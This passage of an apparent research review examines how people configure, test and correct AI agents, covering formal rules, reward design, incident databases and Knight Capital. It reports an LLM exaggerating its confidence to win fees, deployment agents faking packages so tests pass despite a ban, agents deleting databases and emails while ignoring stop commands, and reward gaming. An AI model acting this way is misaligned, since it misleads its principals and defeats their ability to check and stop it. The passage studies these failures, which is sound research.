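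On average, they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants themselves leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but usually failed to spot rules that allowed the blue agent to lose. Approving a bad rule is the more dangerous mistake for a principal because the agent can then act on it, whereas rejecting a good rule creates some extra work.

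An invented rule for this game shows how easily a reader can miss the problem:

F[0,30](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home)

F[0,30] means "at some moment between steps 0 and 30", and ∧ means "and". The rule doesn't specify the order of the two conditions, although it looks like an instruction to fetch the flag and come home. If the agent starts at home, it satisfies the second condition before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. To require a return trip, the second condition has to go inside the first: F[0,30](at the flag ∧ F[0,30](at home)).

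A reader who imagines the agent fetching the flag and returning will see that this plan obeys the faulty rule, and may approve the rule without looking for a plan that also obeys it but loses. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants checked for one winning plan instead of considering all possible plans.

Putting the rule into English doesn't help much. "At some point the agent is at the flag, and at some point it is at home" still suggests a return trip. This may be why participants did no better when they saw the rules as indented English text or decision trees instead of formulas, although they preferred the text.

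Participants were only negligibly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, were very confident either way. People more familiar with these methods tended to score somewhat higher. Participants clearly differed in ability, since their scores varied more than luck would explain. If everyone had had the same 45% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been only about 9 points.

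These results matter partly because researchers often recommend formal rules on the grounds that people can understand them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

Most participants in the experiment had only just learned the notation, which made the task harder, but the red players never moved, so nobody had to predict how an opponent would respond. In the collective-risk dilemma, anyone can look up an entry in an agent's table, but the group's total is hard to predict because each agent's payments depend on the other three.

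### Practice and concrete cases

Siu and four other researchers then tested whether practice helps. Their experiment had 55 participants and used a similar game (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL*). People in the two practice groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a set of rules before they could approve it, or one losing path that obeyed the rules before they could reject it. In one of these groups, software also checked whether the paths obeyed the rules.

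Accuracy was 62% without practice, 66% with practice, and 67% with practice and feedback, but these differences were not significant. The overall average of 65% isn't necessarily an improvement on 2023, because participants now had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%.

The experiment was too small to show that practice is useless. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the results are consistent with practice with feedback having any effect from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The exercise may also have trained the wrong habit. Someone who misreads the flag rule above can easily draw three trips to the flag and back and then approve the rule, even though three winning paths don't rule out a losing one.

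Judging concrete cases may work better than reading rules. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents a tool that generates several candidate rules from a written description, finds cases where the candidates give different results, and asks the user which results are right.

One of their tests used *regular expressions*, patterns that software uses to recognise text. Participants needed a pattern for words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who only read the four candidate patterns, 11 chose the correct one and 19 chose a pattern that accepts only words with an even number of letters. That pattern accepts "ab" and "abab" but wrongly rejects "aba".

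Among people who judged example words instead, 72% ended up with the correct pattern, or 60% if they could also see the candidates. The gain was similar in a task about dates, where participants had to reject every candidate because none was correct. In two other tasks, the gains were smaller and mostly not significant. Even among the 13 readers who said they regularly used regular expressions, none got both the word task and the date task right.

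With this method, the software works out what each rule does, and the principal only has to say whether that is what they want. For the collective-risk dilemma, the software might show a round in which the others paid nothing and have the principal choose whether the agent should then pay 4 or nothing. The principal can make this choice without understanding the whole table. However, the method requires rules written in a language that lets software compute exactly how two rules differ, so it can't be used to compare two prompts to a language model.

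### Generalising from a few answers

People who can't tell from a prompt what a language model will do may rely on what they have seen it do before. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make such inferences. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

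For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. When their estimates did change, the changes followed fairly regular patterns, which a small language model could learn to predict. For example, a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. If a model failed an easy question, people doubted that it could answer a hard one, but they inferred little from success on an easy question.

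A language model's strengths and weaknesses can be quite different from a person's, so these sensible ways to judge a person may not work for a model. Llama-2 70B worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions in one problem, but failed at another problem with almost the same wording.

As a result, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get all correct answers. If the user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

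Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when they gave equal weight to missed opportunities and misplaced trust, but worst when they assumed a cautious user, who relies on a model only if it seems at least 99% likely to be right. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

That conclusion rests on a very small difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 in the cautious case and the best model scored 0.392. Both scores imply that people would have expected a little over a 60% chance of success on questions the model got wrong. The researchers also estimated these expectations with their small language model instead of asking people about each of the eight models. The study's evidence that people overestimate models on questions the models get wrong is stronger than its evidence that larger models make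 this worse.

The models in the study are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience. But newer models can still behave differently in tasks that look alike. For example, GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its stated beliefs in the two-action games that Sobotka and colleagues tested, but did so less often when they added a third action. Someone who had only watched it play the two-action games would have had little reason to expect this.

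Past behaviour can mislead people about agents with explicit rules too. In the 2025 collective-risk experiment, for example, it could have misled people about the seemingly fixed contributors.

### Expecting language models to be rational

People may have expectations about language models in general even if they have never seen a particular agent play. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied these expectations with a guessing game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Players who tie share the prize.

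The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67. If everyone realises this and chooses 67 or less, the target can't exceed 44, and so on. Players who carry this reasoning to the end, and expect the others to do the same, choose zero. In experiments, most people stop much earlier.

In 2024, 72 students played this game against two other participants and against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The proportion who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

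ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, the versions used in the experiment, both chose 50. They gave reasons for their choice but didn't reason all the way to zero, so the students who expected them to choose zero were wrong.

They won anyway. With two choices of 50 and one of zero, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. A player who learned only that they had won would have had no reason to doubt their prediction. In the collective-risk dilemma, the same mistake could cause a group to miss its target if a principal wrongly expects other people's agents to cover a shortfall.

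The evidence that people expect more of language models is fairly weak. All the students played against people before they played against the models, so practice may explain some of the change. In three of the four sessions, students had already had some practice by the time they played the comparable game against people. In those sessions, the average difference was about 4 points instead of 6 and was no longer significant.

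### What an agent should do and what it will do

People who "expect" a fair offer from an agent may think that it will make one or that it should. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured only the second. They asked 2,658 people how socially appropriate various decisions were, and paid a bonus to those whose rating matched the most common one. The bonus encourages people to report the shared norm instead of their personal opinion.

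In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated different ways to split £10 with a recipient who had no say. Some rated splits chosen by a person, and others rated splits chosen by a language model on a person's behalf. The equal split got the highest rating in both cases, but people rated eight of the 11 possible splits lower when a model had chosen them.

Even the equal split lost about 0.2 points on a scale from −1 to 1. People can hardly have thought it unfair to the recipient, so they probably objected in part to delegating the decision at all.

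In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US judged whether it was appropriate to reject an offer to split money, when rejecting it would leave both sides with nothing. They found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They were more accepting of a person rejecting a model's offer than another person's, but only when the offer gave the person rejecting it more than half the money. People may therefore feel freer to reject a generous offer if it comes from a principal's agent rather than from the principal.

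None of this shows what people predict an agent will do. Someone may believe an agent ought to split £10 equally and still be sure it will keep £8. To find out, researchers would have to pay participants for correctly guessing the agent's split.

People could also misconfigure an agent if they confuse how it should behave with how it will behave. A principal who assumes the agent will be honest without being told may leave honesty out of the prompt and get an agent like the cheating sellers in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets.

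### Agents that gain by sounding confident

Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed takes less effort than reading its configuration or studying its record. But the answer may be unreliable if the agent benefits from getting the job. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model and then tests a language model in the same situation.

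In the mathematical model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent that may fail. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, doing the work herself costs 6, and the agent charges 2. Doing it herself leaves her with 4. If the agent succeeds with probability ρ, delegating leaves her with 10ρ − 2 on average, so she should delegate if ρ is above 0.6. With *r* for the value of success, *e* for the cost of her own effort and *c* for the fee, the threshold is

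ρ* = 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

Only the agent knows its chance of success, which is either high or low, say 90% or 30%. It reports one or the other, and collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. Some agents always report honestly, while others try to earn as much as possible in fees over two tasks. The user doesn't know which kind she has, and she finds out whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates the task.

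Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent is not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy. If the user believed that all agents were honest, an agent with a 30% chance of success could claim 90% and collect its fee. It would probably fail, but the user would blame bad luck, so the agent would face no penalty for lying.

The more a user trusts an agent, the more readily she excuses a failure, and the more often the agent can exaggerate its chances of success. If a user hires an agent only when it reports high confidence, a fee-seeking agent does best by always reporting high confidence once its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure. An agent may also understate its chances, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail. But this helps the agent only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

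In the experiment, the researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and it almost never understated its chances. Since it had the true figure, misjudging its own ability can't explain the exaggeration.

The language model exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated the benefit of exaggerating rather than out of honesty. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when in fact she always would have.

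The researchers then gave the language model real mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of being right. They compared the confidence it reported when they asked directly with the confidence it reported in the game:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
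| Accuracy when it reported at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

So the model was already overconfident without any incentive to exaggerate, and the game made this worse. The smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers matters most. A user who knows that an agent always adds 20 points to its confidence can subtract them, but if the agent reports much the same confidence for good and bad answers, she can't work out which to trust by adjusting the numbers.

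Arghal and colleagues estimate that, because of the exaggeration in their first experiment, a user who believes the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If honest reports would earn her $100, she would lose $68, and knowing exactly how the agent exaggerates would recover only about $20 of it.

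The fee is an explicit part of this game, but it is unclear how strongly commercial agents are pushed to sound confident. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training models on human feedback can have a similar effect. Their results are good evidence that a model may exaggerate when exaggeration is rewarded, but they don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

Even with an honest report of an agent's confidence, a principal would have a lot left to predict. A bargaining agent's chance of selling a car for $20,000 depends on the buyer, and a principal who knows the chance is high still doesn't know what the agent will say or concede to make the sale.

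### Observers and principals

Most of the people in these experiments judged agents that someone else had configured:

| Study | Who took part | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues; Hurley and colleagues | Readers of rules that the researchers had supplied | Whether the rules guaranteed a win |
| Prasad and colleagues | People choosing a rule for a purpose that the researchers had set | Which rule, if any, fitted the purpose |
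| Vafa and colleagues | Observers of an unnamed language model | Whether it would answer a question correctly |
| Barak and Costa-Gomes | Opponents of two language models | What number to choose against them |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Outsiders | How appropriate others would consider a decision |
| Arghal and colleagues | No people, only a simulated user | Whether to delegate |

The participants in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues came closest to being principals, because they selected a rule for a particular job. But they didn't choose the job, so the experiment can't show how well people predict an agent that pursues their own aims.

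Principals might predict better than observers because they know what each instruction is for, but they might also do worse. Someone who wrote the faulty flag rule and meant "then come home" will probably read that instruction into it again, while a stranger might notice that it is missing.

Köbis and colleagues asked principals what they expected their agents to do, but only in the die-roll task, where no other player could affect the result. The car-bargaining experiment involved other players, and participants could check their expectations in simulated negotiations before they submitted their prompts.

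A direct test would pay principals for correctly predicting their agents' moves and compare these predictions with what they wanted the agents to do. Suppose a principal in the collective-risk dilemma wants the agent to contribute 4 when the others contribute nothing, and predicts that it will, but the table contains a zero. This principal has made a configuration error and doesn't know it. A principal who correctly predicts the zero but wanted a 4 may have found the table too restrictive, or may have changed their mind. One who correctly predicts all of the agent's replies but is wrong about the group's total understands the agent but did not foresee how it would interact with the others.

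## How errors in a configured agent are found or missed

It is hard for a principal who can't predict what an agent will do to spot its errors from the trouble they cause, because the same bad result can have several causes, and an error may do no harm until long after the principal has stopped looking.

### One price, four possible causes

Suppose someone wants to sell her car by Friday evening. She would like about $20,000, so her agent should ask for $21,000, collect offers all week and then take the best one, provided it beats the $18,000 she could get from a dealer. The agent sells the car for $18,500. At least four explanations fit:

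| Cause | What may have happened | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting | She typed $19,000 as the asking price instead of $21,000 | What she wanted, written down beforehand, and the full prompt |
| A departure by the model | The prompt was right, but the agent accepted an offer on Tuesday | The full prompt and a dated log of the agent's messages |
| Other players | A rival seller cut the price of a similar car to $18,600, so nobody would pay more | The other offers in the market that week |
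| Chance | Most buyers would have paid about $20,000, but the only one who wrote that week would not | Many negotiations with the same prompt and different buyers |

If she guesses wrong, her correction will be useless or harmful. She might raise the asking price when the agent is ignoring deadlines, or set a stricter deadline when a rival has cut its price. She probably has no separate record of what she wanted, because most people write that down only once, in the prompt itself.

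Ruling out chance takes the most work. Suppose the prices that one prompt achieves have a standard deviation of $1,000, and a better prompt would add $500 on average (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1,000/500)² ≈ 63

negotiations with each prompt. Nobody sells that many cars, so she could only learn this from simulated negotiations.

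One error can also mask another. In the four-player collective-risk dilemma, where the group needs 80 units, suppose all four people intend to contribute 2 units per round, but two of their agents each skip one contribution, so the group ends with 76. If researchers correct only one agent and rerun the game, the group ends with 78 and still fails. Changing one thing at a time, the standard way to find a cause, would suggest that neither error mattered, although together they caused the failure.

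### How many tests are enough

Testing can reveal an error before it does any damage. Suppose an error appears in a share *q* of the situations an agent could face, and a tester picks situations independently and at random. The probability that *n* tests all miss the error is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of situations with the error | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed to find it with 95% probability |
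|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detecting an error that affects a share *q* of situations requires 3/*q* tests, or 300 tests if the error affects 1% of situations. An agent that has passed 100 tests could easily still have such an error, which would affect about ten of every 1,000 negotiations it handles.

The figures in the table hold only if the tester recognises the error whenever it appears. If she notices it only half the time, *q* is effectively halved, and she needs 598 tests instead of 299 to find a 1% error.

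The calculation is also too optimistic when other players influence which situations arise. For example, a selling agent might accept any price once a buyer has written "final offer" three times. If 1% of ordinary buyers do this, the error has a *q* of 1% in tests with ordinary buyers. But buyers who know about the weakness will exploit it every time. If 5% of buyers know, the agent fails in almost 6% of its negotiations, and if all buyers know, it fails in every one.

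Predictable partners cause the opposite problem, as with the table entries that were never used in the 2025 collective-risk experiment. A hundred test games against partners who always pay 2 would test the opening payment and one reply a hundred times each, but would never test the replies to partners who pay 0 or 4. If one of those untested replies is wrong, *q* is zero for that error during testing, so no number of such games will find it.

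*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a similar example with a robot that classifies terrain to decide where to drive. When the robot first encounters lava, the classifier produces a meaningless result, and the robot may drive into it. Its designer could have done any amount of testing on grass and gravel without noticing that the reward function had no sensible value for lava.

### Experts who tuned their own reward functions

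Even specialists often miss errors in small tasks that they can test repeatedly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 people design a reward function for an agent that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The researchers call the participants experts. Most were PhD students, and all had studied this kind of learning or used it in research.

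The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random, so it had to keep returning to the water. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

One participant chose these rewards:

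| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

An agent with these rewards does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. It collects 0.3 for nearly every step there, while a trip to the food could leave it thirsty on the way. The rewards still look reasonable, because the best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest.

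Most participants (83%) made remarks that ranked the states by how good each one is. But the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, and only 30% of participants made remarks showing they had considered this.

Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. Many participants had therefore written a reward function that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones.

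Chance explains part of this. The food and water moved at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents had a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of never seeing that layout. Participants who did see it still had to work out whether a poor result came from the reward function, the learning algorithm, its settings or an unlucky training run, and many changed several of these at once.

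Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) *overfitted* their reward functions, meaning that they tailored them too closely to one algorithm. Each of the 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that clearly beat their final one when the researchers tested both with standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward function that scored 138,092 with such an algorithm for one that scored 1,031.

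I find this result less worrying than the wrong reward functions. An abandoned reward function counted as better than the final choice if it won with any one of three algorithms. Participants tried about four reward functions each, so a typical final choice counted as worse if it lost any of about nine comparisons. Participants could also earn a bonus for good performance with the algorithm they had chosen, so tailoring the reward function to that algorithm was not a mistake by that standard, though it would become one if somebody later replaced the algorithm. Principals whose agents run on a language model face this risk whenever the provider updates the model.

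### Checking what a reward function prefers

A wrong reward function is easier to spot if its designer compares whole courses of events instead of single states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is sensible, and so is the large penalty. But a car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns

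0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

points on average, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car in the garage.

Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score. A person ranks several courses of events, and software counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total, so full agreement gives 1. The car example has six pairs, and only the choice between staying parked and risking a crash is in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

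The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same food-and-water task. Without help, the practitioners picked the better one 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart.

This is good evidence that people struggle to find errors by reading reward functions, but much weaker evidence that the score solves the problem. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the same measure of success they used to decide which reward function was better, so the score nearly gave participants the answer. A real principal would first have to produce a reliable ranking.

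*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had watched pairs of landings and chosen the better one in each. All participants could see how many points their current weights gave each landing, but only six also saw the overall score. Agents trained with these six participants' reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

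The difference is large, but with groups this small it is only just significant, and only in a one-sided test. Participants without the score could have worked out much of the same information from the points, so the score may have helped by making what was already on the screen easier to notice. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

### Test cases that look for trouble

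Random tests waste effort on situations the agent already handles well. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that proposes more useful tests. The software treats a designer's current reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the situations the designer has considered. It tracks many reward functions that fit this evidence and proposes the situation where the designer's next answer should rule out the most of them.

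He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts, who designed reward functions for a simulated car that had to change lanes. The experts revised their designs over four rounds, and in each round they saw either a traffic situation the software had chosen to help with the revision, a crowded one, or a random one. The researchers then ran the finished designs in new situations and counted problems such as collisions and leaving the road. The designs revised with the software's proposals caused the fewest problems.

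The most useful situations often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision. These near misses broke none of the researchers' seven criteria and would have passed an automatic check for collisions, but they struck the experts as bad driving.

The experiment was small, the experts came from the researchers' own university, and the other vehicles drove at constant speed whatever the car did. The method can find only errors that its simulator can produce, so in a market the software would also have to propose opponents and predict how they would react to the agent.

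### High scores for bad behaviour

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot learns from it, and the model revises the function based on the results. This speeds up the search for a high score, but someone still has to check that the score measures the right thing.

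Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which system had produced them, and rated how well the robot had completed its task. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that help patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots that walk or crawl.

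The low correlations don't show whether the scores or the raters were wrong. For the robots that help patients, success depends partly on how hard the robot presses, which a video doesn't show. One robot earned a high reward for scratching an itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A person or a language model watching the video could easily miss this.

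For the humanoid robots, the reward itself was clearly flawed. The researchers wrote simple programs that made a robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward as the robots that had learned to move forward. DeepMind (2020) calls exploiting such loopholes *specification gaming* and attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which would make it a configuration error.

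There were only two raters, and both had helped build the benchmark. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (0.83) but less well about whether it had moved naturally (0.54). The exact correlations could change with other raters, but two are enough to establish that a robot rocking in place isn't walking.

The researchers also caught a mistake in their own procedure. A language model had been judging clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and they noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves.

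### Agents that make the tests pass

An agent may also tamper with the tests its principal relies on. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a supervised university report, examines agents that prepare a computer to run a piece of software. These agents typically treat passing tests as proof of success.

Matter gave agents software that required a package they had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. The agent faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against this, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt. The tools that ran the agents mostly reported success.

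The agents' logs were more informative than the test results. In one run, the agent repeated the rule and acknowledged that it should report a failure. It then decided that writing the package itself wasn't really cheating, because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Anyone who read the log would have found the problem at once, but the test results gave no sign of it.

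Agents' instructions also affected whether they admitted failure. In another experiment with two models, a tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own. When Matter combined it with an explicit ban on fake packages and ended the run once the agent reported a problem, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. These samples are small, and the same approach worked less well in one of the existing tools until Matter also replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing the tests.

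In the experiment, an honest agent could not pass, so every pass revealed an error and nobody had to judge the quality of the agent's work. A seller could test a bargaining agent in the same way. If she has told the agent never to accept less than $20,000, she can have it negotiate with a simulated buyer who never offers more than $19,000. If the agent reports a sale, it has either broken her instruction or made a false report.

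### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars because one of its servers was running the wrong code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

Knight used a program to split up customers' orders and send them to the stock market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy new code for this program to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function, so orders with this marker started the old function again on the server that lacked the new code.

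The old function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* describes this as a known defect. While processing 212 small customer orders, the program sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, or over $2 million per customer order, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

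Knight's systems produced dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began, but the company had not set these messages up as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them.

During the incident, Knight's staff also misjudged the cause. They removed the new code from the servers where it was working, and the old function then started on those servers too. They had the car seller's problem on a much larger scale, because they could see the orders going out but not why. It was natural to suspect the new code, which had just gone live.

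Knight needed to compare what was on each server with what should have been there. More tests of the new code would not have helped, since nothing was wrong with it. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and did not adequately review its controls, and the company paid $12 million to settle the charges.

### Which remedies help people find errors

Simulation is the most obvious remedy, and most of the others depend on it, but having a simulator doesn't ensure that people find their errors. Participants in the car-bargaining experiment by Imas and colleagues had one, and some still wrote weaker prompts than others. The experiment had no comparison group without a simulator, so we can't tell how much it helped.

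There is better evidence for using well-chosen test cases. The results of He and Dragan agree with those of Prasad and colleagues, whose software also searched for revealing cases and let people decide what should happen in each.

Summaries such as the alignment score can draw attention to errors, but they are no more reliable than the judgements they are based on. If the car seller never considers what her agent should do when a rival cuts prices, no summary of her preferences will cover that case.

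Formal checks are the only remedy that can prove an error is absent, and they are practical for simple agents. In the four-player collective-risk dilemma with three permitted payments, for example, the three players other than the agent can pay seven different totals in a round, from 0 to 12 units in steps of 2. Only their payments in the first nine rounds can affect what the agent does, so there are 7⁹, or about 40 million, possible histories, and an ordinary computer can check them all quickly. Such a check would have caught every agent in the 2025 experiment whose program allowed it to keep paying after the account had reached 80.

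A language model has far too many possible conversations for such a check, although ordinary software can still enforce simple limits, such as a minimum price. The principal also has to say what the software should check, and people are poor at judging formal rules. A principal who asks the software to confirm that the agent stops paying at 80 will get a reliable answer. But unless the principal also asks what the agent does when the others fall behind, the principal won't learn that it pays nothing in that case.

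## Correcting an agent once it is acting

Reading and testing miss some errors, however thorough they are. The principal's last chance to limit the damage from these errors is to correct the agent while it works. The principal has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and stop the agent before it takes an irreversible step.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a car seller has told her agent to accept no less than $20,000, but the agent offers the car for $18,500. Her phone alerts her at once. With invented but plausible times, her correction takes just over a minute:

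| What she has to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 20 seconds |
| Read the conversation and find the wrong offer | 30 seconds |
| Decide to withdraw it | 10 seconds |
| Stop the agent | 5 seconds |
| Total | 65 seconds |

The buyer's agent accepts after five seconds, and acceptance is binding, so the buyer is a minute too late to stop the deal. Reacting faster would hardly help, because just reading the conversation takes six times as long as closing the deal. But if the marketplace waited two minutes after acceptance before making deals binding, she would have a minute to spare.

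That delay does little good without the alert. If she only checks the log every ten minutes, she has to look within 80 seconds after the offer to leave the 45 seconds she needs for the other steps. The chance of that is 80/600, or about 13%.

Real agents can be just as fast. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that took about nine seconds to delete the database a company's live service depended on, along with the backups, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

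In another case, a director at Meta watched an agent start deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to shut the program down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people using a tool that displays a coding agent's steps usually looked up the parts they had questions about instead of following every step. This saves time, but people who don't suspect a problem have no reason to check, so they can miss errors that aren't obvious.

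### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues collected their cases from two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for the names of agent products, for records tagged as involving agents, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695.

Two of the researchers drafted categories from 200 of these incidents, and the team revised them over more than sixteen rounds. The two then coded 139 incidents separately to check that they agreed, which they mostly did, and divided up the rest. They rated autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or watched. An incident could belong to several categories:

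| When it arises | Failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: people can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
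| | Insufficient control: people can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices the error before it has consequences | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
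| | No effective repair: people can't undo or put right what happened | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 54 | 5 |

All 12 failures occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. For example, when repair was impossible, a low-autonomy chatbot might keep repeating a false accusation against a journalist, while a high-autonomy agent that was supposed to clear one project's cache deleted an entire drive, bypassing the recycle bin.

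Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. Whoever deploys the agent chooses how much that is, so the same model on the same task can leave its user with more or less control.

The car seller's arithmetic makes this very plausible, but the incidents can't prove it, because they involve different products, tasks and users, and most of the high-autonomy cases are recent. Of the 60 cases without a timely intervention, 54 involved high autonomy, but this follows partly from the definition, because an agent that acts alone for longer is more likely to finish before anyone looks. Wang and colleagues propose a proper test, which would keep the model and the task the same and vary only how often a person is involved.

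Incident databases have other limits. They contain only failures that somebody noticed and made public, so severe cases and consumer products are probably overrepresented. They don't record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have reversed the result. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. This suggests that about 230 relevant incidents are missing, or a quarter of the total, although none of the 23 required a new category.

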